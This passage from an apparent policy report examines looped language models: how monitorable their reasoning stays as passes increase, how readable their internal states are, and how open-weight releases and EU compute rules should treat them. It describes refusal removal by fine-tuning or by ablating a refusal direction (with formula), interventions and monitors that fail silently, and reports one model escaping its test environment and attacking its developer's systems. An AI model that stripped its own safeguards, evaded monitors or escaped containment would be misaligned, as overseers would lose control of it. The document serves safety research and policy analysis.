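Even if the shorter text is legible and faithful, it may leave out something an overseer needs. Watching what the model does is a poor substitute, since in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its reasoning.

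*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests monitoring directly by running Ouro models with four, six and eight passes on eight tasks. In tests of this kind, a cue in the prompt changes the model's behaviour, and the monitor has to detect the cue's influence. The researchers kept only questions where the cue had an effect at all three depths, so that they could compare the depths on the same questions.

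In stress tests, monitorability fell with more passes on three tasks, covering logic, science and engineering, and stayed fairly stable on the other five. On three of those five, however, monitoring the model's actions became much less effective, while monitoring its reasoning did not. This is worrying for an overseer who plans to rely on actions when the reasoning becomes unreliable.

Ouro performs worse when run for more than the four passes it was trained with, which could explain some of the decline in monitorability. The experiment is a realistic test of what happens when a user increases the number of passes, but it can't show how a model would behave if its developer had trained it with eight.

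### Ouro's refusals

Ouro's developers also measured how often their models gave harmful answers with one to eight passes. They used HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score each reply from 1 to 5 (most harmful). The replies became safer as the number of passes increased, even beyond the four used in training.

With four passes, three of the 1.4B reasoning model's replies to 330 requests (0.9%) got a 5, compared with one (0.3%) for the 2.6B version and three (0.9%) for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking. These differences could easily be luck.

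The developers offer a plausible explanation. They took 100 harmless and 100 harmful questions, all beginning with "How to", and compared the 1.4B model's internal states after it had read them. The two groups moved further apart with more passes, and most questions that led to unsafe replies lay near the boundary between them. Extra computation apparently helps the model recognise what someone is asking for. Beyond four passes, replies may also be less harmful because Ouro becomes less competent, and a reply has to be reasonably competent to be very harmful.

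A model can get better at refusing harmful requests and still become harder to monitor. Ouro gets safer on HEx-PHI at six and eight passes, while its monitorability falls on some tasks.

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, tested whether models still refuse requests when something disturbs the loop. They studied eight open models with 1.3 to 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo feed the encoded prompt back into the loop at every pass. LoopUS (a conversion of Qwen3-1.7B) and the four versions of Ouro carry the prompt only in the state that goes from each pass to the next.

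The researchers added random noise to the loop's starting state at the last token of the prompt. When the noise was twice as large as the state, Ouro 1.4B refused 25% of the requests in the safety tests, down from 73%. Most of the changed replies weren't harmful. Of 73 changed replies, 12 complied with the harmful request, 24 answered a harmless misreading of it, and 25 began a reasoning trace that never reached an answer. When the noise was four times as large as the state, every model that carries the prompt in its state produced broken or unrelated text. Noise 50 times as large hardly affected the models that feed the prompt back in.

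This comparison favours Huginn's design, because noise in Ouro's starting state damages the prompt, whereas Huginn starts from a random state anyway and gets a clean copy of the prompt at every pass. Random noise is also a crude disturbance, and someone with the weights could look for a more effective one. The result still gives developers another reason to feed the prompt back in, besides the stability benefits found during training.

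### Reading the states between passes

Hidden reasoning would be less of a problem if researchers could translate the states between passes into words. The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the model's final prediction step to an intermediate state. With Huginn, researchers can also use the coda lens, which runs the state through the model's two closing layers before that step.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used both methods to look for step-by-step arithmetic in Huginn, which was told to answer immediately. A model solving 2 × 3 + 1 in steps would compute 6 and then 7, so 6 should become prominent first. In 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer became prominent together within a few passes, with the final answer ahead from the start. In most examples the order briefly reversed around the sixth pass,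 and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Huginn isn't an ideal model for this test, because it got only 19% of the full set of 2,000 easy questions right. It also gained little from further passes on GSM8K, the grade-school maths test. Without written reasoning, it scored 3.1% with four passes, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. With written reasoning it reached 24.9% under strict marking, so for Huginn at least, extra passes did not make up for leaving out the written steps.

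Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, found much more structure in the same model. They gave Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions, repeating each with 25 orderings of the options. They ran 30 passes and used the closing layers to read each option's probability after every pass. When asked what starfish are, for example, Huginn first favoured "fish" and then switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm".

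Cui and Ye counted a switch only if the model had favoured each answer for at least three passes in a row. They found switches in 32% of cases. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and in 52% the new answer was correct. They describe this as error correction, but the other 48% of switches ended on a wrong answer. Accuracy was higher in cases with a switch, but switching may not be the cause, because the model may switch more often on certain kinds of question.

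Huginn also took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously wrong. The paper's abstract describes this as a 54% reduction for the easy version, but the reduction is 35% when measured from the harder version.

These findings can both be right, because Huginn may compare several answers without computing intermediate results in order. Cui and Ye call looped models "uniquely transparent", but their readings show which answer the model favours at each pass without showing why, which is usually what an overseer wants to know.

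Ouro's developers also tested whether the model's answers change between passes. They asked Ouro 1.4B whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from the website Quora had the same meaning. The answers after the second and third passes agreed 55.1% of the time, and those after the second and fourth agreed 36.1% of the time. The developers conclude that the loop is a faithful reasoning process, because the later passes change the answer.

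The later passes clearly affect Ouro's answers. But two random yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time, so agreement of 36% suggests a general shift, such as from mostly "yes" to mostly "no", more than a fresh judgment of each pair. The developers also define faithfulness in terms of the sequence of internal states, so the result is no evidence that the text Ouro writes, which is what a monitor reads, is faithful.

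Olszowiec and colleagues found that in Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer were already final after the first pass. Only Huginn settled gradually, with 33% of tokens final after one pass and 90% after eight to eleven. The leading token changed about as often on harder maths problems as on easier ones.

The disagreement probably arises because these figures are averages over whole answers. Most tokens in a sentence are easy to predict, but the verdict on a pair of Quora questions is a single token on which the model may be undecided. The averages are therefore a poor guide to the few tokens that matter most. Judging by the averages, though, a monitor that logged Ouro's prediction after every pass would probably get mostly repeated copies of the finished text.

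They also found that Ouro's reasoning versions got worse at predicting the next token of a maths prompt with nearly every pass, even though these models need several passes to solve competition problems. Fine-tuning for reasoning trained them to write solutions, which is a different skill from predicting the wording of someone else's question.

Some related models feed internal states back in instead of writing out steps. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines such models on arithmetic with remainders. Researchers could recover intermediate results for many composite divisors, but for prime divisors the signs of those results largely disappeared and accuracy dropped. So when researchers find no hidden steps, the model may not be taking any.

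*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) goes beyond reading internal states by changing them. Its researchers made pairs of route-finding problems that differed in two connections, copied an internal state from one problem into the other, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Only one of the three designs they tested relied strongly on a repeated search. This intervention is more convincing than a decoded word because it shows that the model uses the state.

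### Whether existing tools carry over

Some of the best evidence on tools comes from Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. The Jacobian lens is a tool that other researchers developed for ordinary transformers. It measures how small changes in the state at one layer affect the state at a later layer, averages this over many texts, and stores the result as a matrix:

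J = average of ∂h(later) / ∂h(earlier).

Multiplying an intermediate state by J estimates what that state contributes later, and the model's final step can turn the estimate into words. This sometimes reveals a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Wang and Reid applied the tool to Ouro 2.6B, Huginn and an ordinary 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Standard recording software stores one state per layer, so when a layer runs four times, the software keeps only the last state and gives no warning. Wang and Reid wrote an adapter that treats each repeat as a separate layer. Even with the adapter, the lens failed when they aimed it at the final state, the usual target in an ordinary model. It returned punctuation for Ouro's first three passes, which could easily have led someone to conclude that nothing was happening in them.

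Aiming a separate lens at the end of each pass solved the problem. Given "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lenses found words such as "boots" and "footwear" in Ouro's first pass and, by the second, "Italy", which wasn't in the prompt. But they couldn't follow "Italy" from one pass into the next. During training, the output step had to predict tokens from the state after every pass. Wang and Reid think each pass therefore converts its results into a form close to tokens, and the next pass works them out again.

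In Huginn, the lens worked over only about two passes, but the researchers could read the same content throughout all 16 by using a series of lenses. Huginn keeps this content by recomputing it from the prompt. When Wang and Reid swapped the encoded prompt for a different one partway through, even after the twelfth pass, the model answered the new prompt in all 30 trials.

Researchers editing Ouro's states had to repeat each change in every remaining pass, because the model otherwise tended to restore the original content. In Huginn, only changes in roughly the last two passes had any effect. A safety measure that suppresses a harmful concept at one layer of an ordinary transformer might therefore do nothing in a looped model, and its developer could fail to notice.

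Lenses fitted to different passes of Huginn were nearly identical, so researchers can fit one and reuse it for the others. Olszowiec and colleagues found that attention heads, at least in the last layer of the loop, keep the same role from pass to pass. If that holds for other layers, researchers can describe each head once instead of once per pass.

Whether an intermediate state is readable seems to depend more on training than on looping. Ouro's training applied the output step after every pass, and Huginn's varied the number of passes, so in both models the output step had to work at several depths. The same should be true of the variable-loop model, because its training also varied the number of passes. Inkling 2 Mini always makes three passes, so its earlier states may be harder to read.

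Researchers have begun to build tools specifically for looped models. *Step-Resolved Data Attribution for Looped Transformers* describes a way to trace how much a training example affected each pass. An ordinary influence score gives only one total, which can hide an example's opposite effects on an early pass and a later one.

All this work has involved small models. Wang and Reid's examples come from only a few prompts. Ouro and Huginn differ in layout, training and whether they feed the prompt back in, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the differences in their results.

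### What researchers needed the weights for

A closed developer could have run every one of these experiments on its own model and published the results. Outsiders would have needed different kinds of access for different tests:

| Test | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| No-CoT time horizon | An interface that can turn written reasoning off |
| Effect of passes on the horizon, refusals or sabotage | The same kind of interface, with a setting for the number of passes |
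| Effect of passes on chain-of-thought monitoring | That setting and the full reasoning text |
| Reading, disturbing or editing internal states | Weights and code, or special access at the developer |
| Tracing the influence of training examples | Weights, code and the training examples |

The tests most relevant to monitoring therefore didn't strictly require a release. The UK AI Security Institute measured Astra's time horizon without publishing any weights, and OpenAI could let selected researchers vary a model's depth if the design allows it. Redwood Research has proposed that companies report their models' architectures and what the models can do without written reasoning. The reports would also cover internal prototypes close to the frontier, which outsiders otherwise learn about late or never. Companies would also disclose whether agents exchange internal states or keep them in shared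 memories.

Interpretability research depends much more on access to the weights, and releasing them made it cheap. Olszowiec and colleagues used about 500 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $1,000 at $2 an hour. Cui and Ye list no institution. A company offering special access would probably have turned away most researchers like these, if only because supervising them takes staff time.

Open weights also let people check one another's claims. Lu and colleagues, Cui and Ye, and Wang and Reid all examined Huginn and reached different conclusions, partly because they read its internal states in different ways. If Huginn's developers had kept the weights private, the public might have heard only one of these accounts and had no way to question it.

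Most of this benefit came from Huginn and Ouro, both released in 2025. The November release adds the variable-loop model, which has more than seven times as many parameters as the largest looped model in these studies and is a capable programming agent. Researchers can use it to study sabotage and monitoring in realistic tasks that Ouro can't do. Local Model Watch says a compressed copy needs at least 24 GB of memory, which a good home graphics card can provide, though the site left out some of its own measurements for licensing reasons.

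Inkling 2 Mini is less useful for this purpose because its number of passes is fixed. A developer whose main aim was to help safety researchers could publish a variable-loop model and keep its best product closed. Here the two models score almost the same on coding, so keeping Inkling 2 Mini closed would have withheld little capability.

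## Deciding whether and how to release the weights

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer has to judge the risks before release. Thinking Machines Lab and OpenAI have both done this by comparing a new model with the ones people can already download. The comparison works reasonably well for a familiar design, but it leaves out what a new architecture makes possible in later models.

### Marginal risk

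Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and published knowledge already make possible. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack with the help of existing models, and 10% succeed. If a new model raises the success rate to 11%, it adds one successful attack. If it also runs on a laptop, so that 200 people try, there are 22 successes, 12 more than before. Comparing only the success rates would miss most of that increase.

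Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how the company applied this reasoning to its first two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also asked whether the models' handling of images and audio, their accessibility or the ease of customising them would make a harmful capability easier to use.

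The company's own tests covered three areas. For weapons and hacking, it tested what the models know and whether they can apply it. It also tested direct requests for harmful content and harmful behaviour by agents. The last set paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio.

Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treats vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognises when someone is testing it. None found a capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of other open-weight models.

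Finally, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. It gives no scores in this account and doesn't name the comparison models, so readers can't judge how close the result was.

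OpenAI used a harder test in 2025 for gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with GPT-oss*, the company trained the model on dangerous skills, such as planning cyberattacks. Even then, the model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for "high" risk. Training on the dangerous subject also shows how much capability an attacker could add, whereas training a model to comply mostly reveals what it can already do.

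### Removing refusals and withholding knowledge

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this by training the model on examples of it complying. No provider can notice this or cut off access. Thinking Machines Lab therefore doesn't count refusals as a durable safeguard for an open-weight model.

Some methods need even less work. The company cites a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, who found that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's internal state. Researchers can estimate this direction by subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. If r is the result, scaled to length one, they replace each state h with

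h − (r · h) × r.

With r = (1, 0), for example, the state (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). The edit removes the part of the state that triggers refusals and leaves the rest unchanged. The edit may take more work in a looped model, because Ouro tended to restore content that researchers changed unless they repeated the change on every pass. Ordinary fine-tuning avoids that problem.

Other work the company cites suggests that refusals are easy to remove because refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so it has little influence once the model has begun to comply.

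Protection from filtering the training data may last longer. If a developer removes documents about dangerous biology before training, the model never learns their contents, and an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this could work in biology because much of the relevant knowledge is specific findings, such as protocols and reagents, that a model can't easily work out by reasoning. It cites early experiments, including *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in which filtering lowered scores on tests of harmful capability and left unrelated abilities intact.

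Filtering should suit looped models fairly well, since extra passes improve reasoning but don't add stored facts. The passes might help a model infer something from the facts that remain, though. A model can also look things up, and Inkling 2 Mini searches unusually well. Filtering seems less promising for hacking, which draws on the same programming skills that customers want. Thinking Machines Lab calls the approach an open research question.

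### Judging a new technique

If looping had been a secret until Inkling 2 Mini came out, a marginal-risk test of the model would still have given the same result, because Inkling 2 Mini performs about as well overall as Qwen3.8 27B, which was already available. But the release would have given every large developer a technique that might matter far more in a model 30 times the size.

The test also focuses on misuse by the public, while the main worry about looping is that companies will find their own agents harder to monitor. A company can build a looped model for internal use without having to decide whether to release it.

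A developer could reply that whoever builds the larger model should test it, since nobody can evaluate a model that doesn't exist yet. This is sensible if later developers do test their models, but they may not. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable evaluations.

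One can also fairly reply that blaming a release for everything others might build on it would rule out most published research, including the variable-loop model, which Thinking Machines Lab released partly so that others could study monitoring.

Estimating the technique's marginal effect separately from the model's would be enough, though. Developers would ask who still lacks the technique, how much sooner the release would give it to them, and what harm could follow. Large developers probably gained a few weeks at most from Inkling 2 Mini, so this estimate wouldn't have changed the decision to release it. The estimate could change the decision for a model that uses a technique nobody has published.

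Judging each release by its marginal risk can also let total risk build up, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every release adds 5% to the existing risk, each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but after ten releases the risk has grown by 63%. Transformer makes a related criticism of OpenAI's comparison, calling it a "moving target" tied to the company's internal framework.

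Developers can answer that the baseline has moved, because withholding a model protects hardly anyone if attackers can already download an equally capable one. Thinking Machines Lab adds that defences also improve, so a model that is too dangerous to release today may be less dangerous in a year.

Both answers are reasonable for a single developer, but neither limits the total increase in risk. The second also depends on measuring how well prepared defenders are, and the company says it hasn't settled how to do that. A fixed reference point would help. If developers agreed to stay within 20% of the risk at the start of a given year, the fourth successive 5% increase would exceed the limit. OpenAI's "high" threshold serves a similar purpose, although OpenAI sets it and can change it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and context instead of precedent.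 That would also weaken the ratchet, as long as "demonstrated safety" means more than being no worse than the last model.

### Capability added after the tests

Even a careful test covers only the model as it exists at the time. In August 2026 Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight release. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that Z.ai attributed the gains to post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on text. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* gives Z.ai's figures:

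| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploiting security flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CyberGym (security tasks) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed on a six-hour budget | 39 | 130 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 46.2% | 66.9% |

Z.ai used more training tasks and computing power than most people who download a model could afford. But a well-funded group could have attempted something similar with GLM-5.2's weights. Z.ai also said the hacking skills had improved faster than it expected.

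Looping gives users another way to add capability. Users of the variable-loop model can raise the number of passes, which improved its serial reasoning even when it ran more passes than it had in training. Others can add loops to an ordinary model, as Z.ai and Titus did. An evaluator who only repeats layers without training may underestimate how much capability added loops can provide, since Digisensus got no reliable gain that way.

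To test a model with a variable number of passes, an evaluator would have to vary at least the passes, the fine-tuning and whether the model may write out its reasoning. Testing every combination quickly gets expensive, so it makes sense to find the best number of passes first. A small plan might look like this, with each round run both with and without written reasoning:

| Round | Version tested | Passes | Tasks | Runs |
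|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As released | 1, 3, 5 and 10 | 100 harmless tasks that need similar skills | 800 |
| 2 | Fine-tuned to comply | 3, and the best number from round 1 | 100 dangerous tasks | 400 |
| 3 | Also trained on the dangerous subject, at the best number of passes | The best number | The same 100 | 200 |
| 4 | An existing open-weight model after each kind of fine-tuning | Its usual setting | The same 100 | 400 |

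Round 1 uses harmless tasks because a model that refuses would look weak at any number of passes. Round 3 trains the model with the higher number of passes, since it may not use the extra passes well until it has been trained with them. The existing model gets the same fine-tuning as the new one, because otherwise the comparison would exaggerate the added risk.

Suppose the new model solves 24% of the dangerous tasks in round 2 with three passes, and its rival solves 25%. After training on the dangerous subject, the new model solves 40% and its rival 30%. An evaluator who stopped at three passes would have found no added risk. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the ten-point gap could still be luck. The evaluator should repeat the last two rounds with 400 tasks, which would halve the margin.

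The 1,800 runs would cost about $2,200 at the per-task prices Artificial Analysis measured for Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8 27B. Runs with ten passes would cost more. The fine-tuning and the specialists who write and grade dangerous tasks would probably cost far more than the runs. For a model with a fixed number of passes, or none, the evaluator would also need to train a looped version.

The plan still gives only a minimum for what others could achieve. A developer could add a safety margin, but one large enough to cover another jump like the 30 points on ExploitBench would let it release very few strong models. Developers can at least avoid repeating tests that would reveal nothing new. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) applies OpenAI's earlier worst-case results to two models derived from gpt-oss, because OpenAI had added no biological or cybersecurity data. That is sensible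 for OpenAI's own derivatives, but the company can't check what everyone else adds.

### What each kind of release holds back

A developer can hold back the model, the technique, or some of each:

| Choice | What it holds back of the model | What it holds back of the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | The weights, and any use of the model | Practical details the paper leaves out |
| Interface only | The weights and internal states | Nearly everything, unless the developer describes it |
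| Hosted fine-tuning | The weights, though users can change the model's behaviour | Most of it, though users can see how the model responds to training |
| Early access for researchers and defenders | The model, from everyone else | Nothing from people who can inspect the internals; most of it from the rest |
| Weights without the training recipe | Nothing needed to run or change it | How to train such a model well |
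| Everything | Nothing | Nothing |

Publishing only a paper gives competitors the idea without giving the public the model. Offering the model through an interface, without describing how it works, lets the public use it while keeping the idea from competitors. For example, OpenAI sells access to GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders still don't know whether it uses a looped architecture.

Hosted fine-tuning is a compromise. Thinking Machines Lab's service, Tinker, lets customers train a model with their own data and methods. The company keeps the weights and can monitor use and withdraw access. It acknowledges that fine-tuning allows more misuse than an ordinary interface. It also earns money from Tinker, which is a reason to be a little wary of its enthusiasm for this stage.

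Early access gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses. For example, Anthropic first gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. A developer that lets safety researchers study a model's internal states has to trust them with the technique as well.

In many staged releases, the developer publishes the technique but withholds the weights. The Shanghai company MiniMax launched M4 on 3 December 2026 with a technical report on its architecture, including a new form of attention that cuts the cache to a quarter of its size. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reports that M4 escaped its test environment during development and attacked the company's systems. MiniMax reduced some hacking abilities in the public version and offers a separate edition to approved security researchers.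 It hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks, after internal and outside reviews.

This order makes sense if the danger lies in M4's hacking skills. But competitors can start work from the report before the reviews are finished, so a developer worried about the architecture itself would have to delay its description as well as the weights.

### What openness is worth

Open weights let outsiders inspect a model and change what they don't like. Thinking Machines Lab points out that researchers had to study open weights directly to learn how shallow refusals are. Multiverse Computing needs the weights to reduce political bias in its versions of GLM models.

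Openness also spreads the ability to build AI. If only a few companies released strong models, and only through interfaces, everyone else would depend on those companies' prices and policies. Transformer mentions startups, teachers and governments among those who would lack access without openness.

Local control matters most to organisations with sensitive data or a lot of software built around one model. It lets them keep their data on their own servers, and no supplier can withdraw the model. Xataka points out that a customer like Revolut, which runs GLM-5.3 itself, can't run GLM-5.4 that way until Z.ai publishes the weights. Until then, it has to pay Z.ai for access or stay with the older model.

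Defenders also build on open weights. OpenAI turned gpt-oss into models that classify content according to a policy the user supplies, and published those too. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

These benefits, like the risks, depend on what is already available. If similar models exist, a new one may add little risk, but it may also add little for people who want to inspect or run a model. Inkling 2 Mini added something new by putting a stronger model on laptops and including a looped model that researchers can run at different depths. Another large model of a familiar design would offer less, unless it were considerably better or cheaper to run.

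### Inkling 2 Small and GLM-5.4

Thinking Machines Lab followed its own framework with Inkling 2 Small, a 594-billion-parameter model that it announced on 5 November 2026. At first, customers could use and fine-tune the model only through Tinker and couldn't download their fine-tuned versions. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. Customers therefore had access before the testing was finished, which is reasonable only because the company could still withdraw that access.

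It is unclear whether the weights came out on schedule. Thinking Machines Lab had kept a similar promise in the summer. When it released the first Inkling in July, it held back Inkling-Small until testing was complete, and its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives 30 July as the release date, about two weeks later. With Inkling 2 Mini, the company offered the weights and Tinker access on the same day, without a waiting period.

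A week is long enough to run tests, but probably too short for defenders to do much with the results. The company also hasn't said what evidence would stop a release. It plans to publish a more detailed framework with stop conditions, which would let outsiders check whether the company could decide after a delay not to release the weights.

Z.ai also delayed weights for safety reasons. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes this period as a safety evaluation with vetted security partners. It contrasts the temporary limit with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

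According to Xataka, Z.ai kept its promise but replaced the MIT licence with one that requires a security review for providers with more than $10 billion in revenue. This requirement may make large hosting companies more careful, but it does nothing to stop an attacker who downloads the weights anonymously.

The delay was probably too short for projects to fix many of the vulnerabilities. Z.ai and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and My Big Plunge reports that only 53 findings were public when Z.ai announced the model. Z.ai was still notifying the affected projects, many of which would have needed more than two weeks to write a fix and get users to install it.

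Z.ai set no date for releasing GLM-5.4's weights, only the condition of "necessary safety hardening" that Willison quoted. Subscribers could use the model from 23 November, but Xataka reported that the separate paid API would stay closed until a safety evaluation was finished. IT之家 reported the API's opening on 2 December, the same day Multiverse Computing began offering the model through its own service. The weights were still unavailable in early December.

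If the hardening consists mainly of more refusal training, anyone who downloads the weights can undo it. The wait would do more lasting good if Z.ai used it to help others fix the flaws that GLM-5.4 can find. Xataka suspects a commercial motive, since Z.ai had already begun raising prices and now earns money from people who might otherwise run the model themselves. Z.ai could have both safety and commercial motives, and they would be easier to tell apart if it published its conditions for ending the wait. Xataka also mentions that Chinese researchers have proposed making such hardening standard for all open models, but that would require a clearer definition of when hardening is complete.

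The wait doesn't keep looping from Z.ai's competitors, because the company has already described its method.

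## Which laws reach weights, and which reach techniques

Once Z.ai publishes GLM-5.4's weights, it may have obligations to European regulators, and American agencies may one day bar their contractors from using the model. Z.ai's description of the loop has no such consequences, and none of the main AI rules in the European Union, the United States or China restricts publishing an architecture. The EU's AI Act gives developers a reason to publish one.

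| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Open weights | Published technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force, enforceable since August | Covered, with lighter duties for many free releases | Not covered |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | Covers models with systemic risk | Matters only as a feature of a model under assessment |
| US export controls | In force | Excluded | Excluded |
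| US rule on model weights, January 2025 | Withdrawn | Excluded; covered closed weights only | Not covered |
| House chairs' report, November 2026 | Recommendations | Would bar Chinese models from some uses | Not covered |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee | Would cover even possession | Not covered |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Proposed in April | Not covered | Covers improper copying through a model's answers |
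| China's rules for generative AI services | In force | Cover public services in China | Not covered |

### The EU's duties and the open-source exemption

The AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

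A provider must write documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can designate models below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

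These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to EUbusiness. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are a different part of the Act, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write the documentation if they meet certain conditions. CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists them: a free and open-source licence, no monetisation, and public information on the model's parameters, architecture and use. The copyright policy and the data summary are still compulsory, and models with systemic risk get no exemption.

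A developer that wants the lighter duties therefore has to describe its architecture in public. This is an awkward incentive if people are worried about the architecture itself. The disclosure requirement makes little difference to looping, because the inference code reveals the loop anyway. The licence condition may have more effect. Apache 2.0 and MIT should qualify, but GLM-5.3's custom licence, with its security review for the largest providers, probably doesn't.

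Someone who publishes only a paper puts no model on the market and has no duties under these rules.

### Counting compute when layers repeat

The Commission chose training compute as its measure partly because providers can estimate it easily. The rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, but providers have to count a looped model's repeated parameters once for each pass.

If Inkling 2 Mini looped throughout training, its training compute should be estimated from 5.4 billion active parameters, which counts repeats. An estimate based on 3.4 billion, which doesn't, would be too low by a factor of about 1.6. Thinking Machines Lab hasn't published the number of training tokens, so the 20 trillion used in the table is an assumption. The last row is for a hypothetical model with the size and training data of Z.ai's GLM-5 that looped as much as Inkling 2 Mini from the start of training.

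| Model | Training tokens | Operations, counting parameters once | Operations, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 7.7 trillion | 6.5 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| A model like Inkling 2 Mini | 20 trillion | 4.1 × 10²³ | 6.5 × 10²³ |
| A looped model with 40 billion active parameters | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

The mistake makes no difference for the model like Inkling 2 Mini, which lies between the two thresholds either way and would need more than 300 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵. But Ouro 1.4B crosses the threshold for general-purpose models, and the large model crosses the one for systemic risk, only if the repeats count.

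The higher figures are correct, since the Act refers to the computation used in training. A developer that multiplies its chips by their running time and average speed will include the repeats automatically. An outsider or a small company working from the parameter count on a model card is more likely to leave them out. The Commission could prevent this mistake with one sentence in its guidelines.

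Even a correct count of training compute leaves out what happens after training. A user who raises the variable-loop model from three passes to ten makes it deeper, but the training compute stays the same.

### When a conversion creates a new provider

Turning an ordinary model into a looped one can take very little training, and the EU's rules for modified models depend on how much training the modifier does. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and even then its duties cover only the modification.

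If an outside company had added the loop to GLM-5, its limit would have been about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, because training GLM-5 took about 6.8 × 10²⁴. If the loop took a tenth of the original compute, as in Z.ai's small-scale test, adding it would have used about 0.7 × 10²⁴. The company could then have made the model as deep as GLM-5.4 without becoming a provider. Digisensus looped two finished models without training them, so it used no training compute.

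artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also gives fixed limits of a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. These serve as a fallback when the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute. If Z.ai had kept its training data and model size secret, the same conversion could be about 20 times over the lower limit, and the company would become a provider after all. Its legal position would depend on how much Z.ai had disclosed, which has nothing to do with how much the model had changed.

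A modifier that passes the limit for a systemic-risk model must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. But GLM-5 was probably not a systemic-risk model, and GLM-5.4 may not be one either. Z.ai is already the provider, so its conversion counts toward the running total, bringing it to about 7.5 × 10²⁴. The total would reach 10²⁵ only if the remaining training, such as reinforcement learning, took another 2.5 × 10²⁴. That is possible, but Z.ai hasn't published the figure.

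The one-third rule is sensible for ordinary fine-tuning, since few people who adapt a model for their own documents should have to report to EU regulators. It works badly for looping because a change that takes little compute can alter something an earlier safety assessment relied on. The Commission could add a second test for modifications that increase a model's depth or let internal states pass between tokens. A bank that fine-tunes a looped model would still be exempt.

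### Architecture in the Code of Practice

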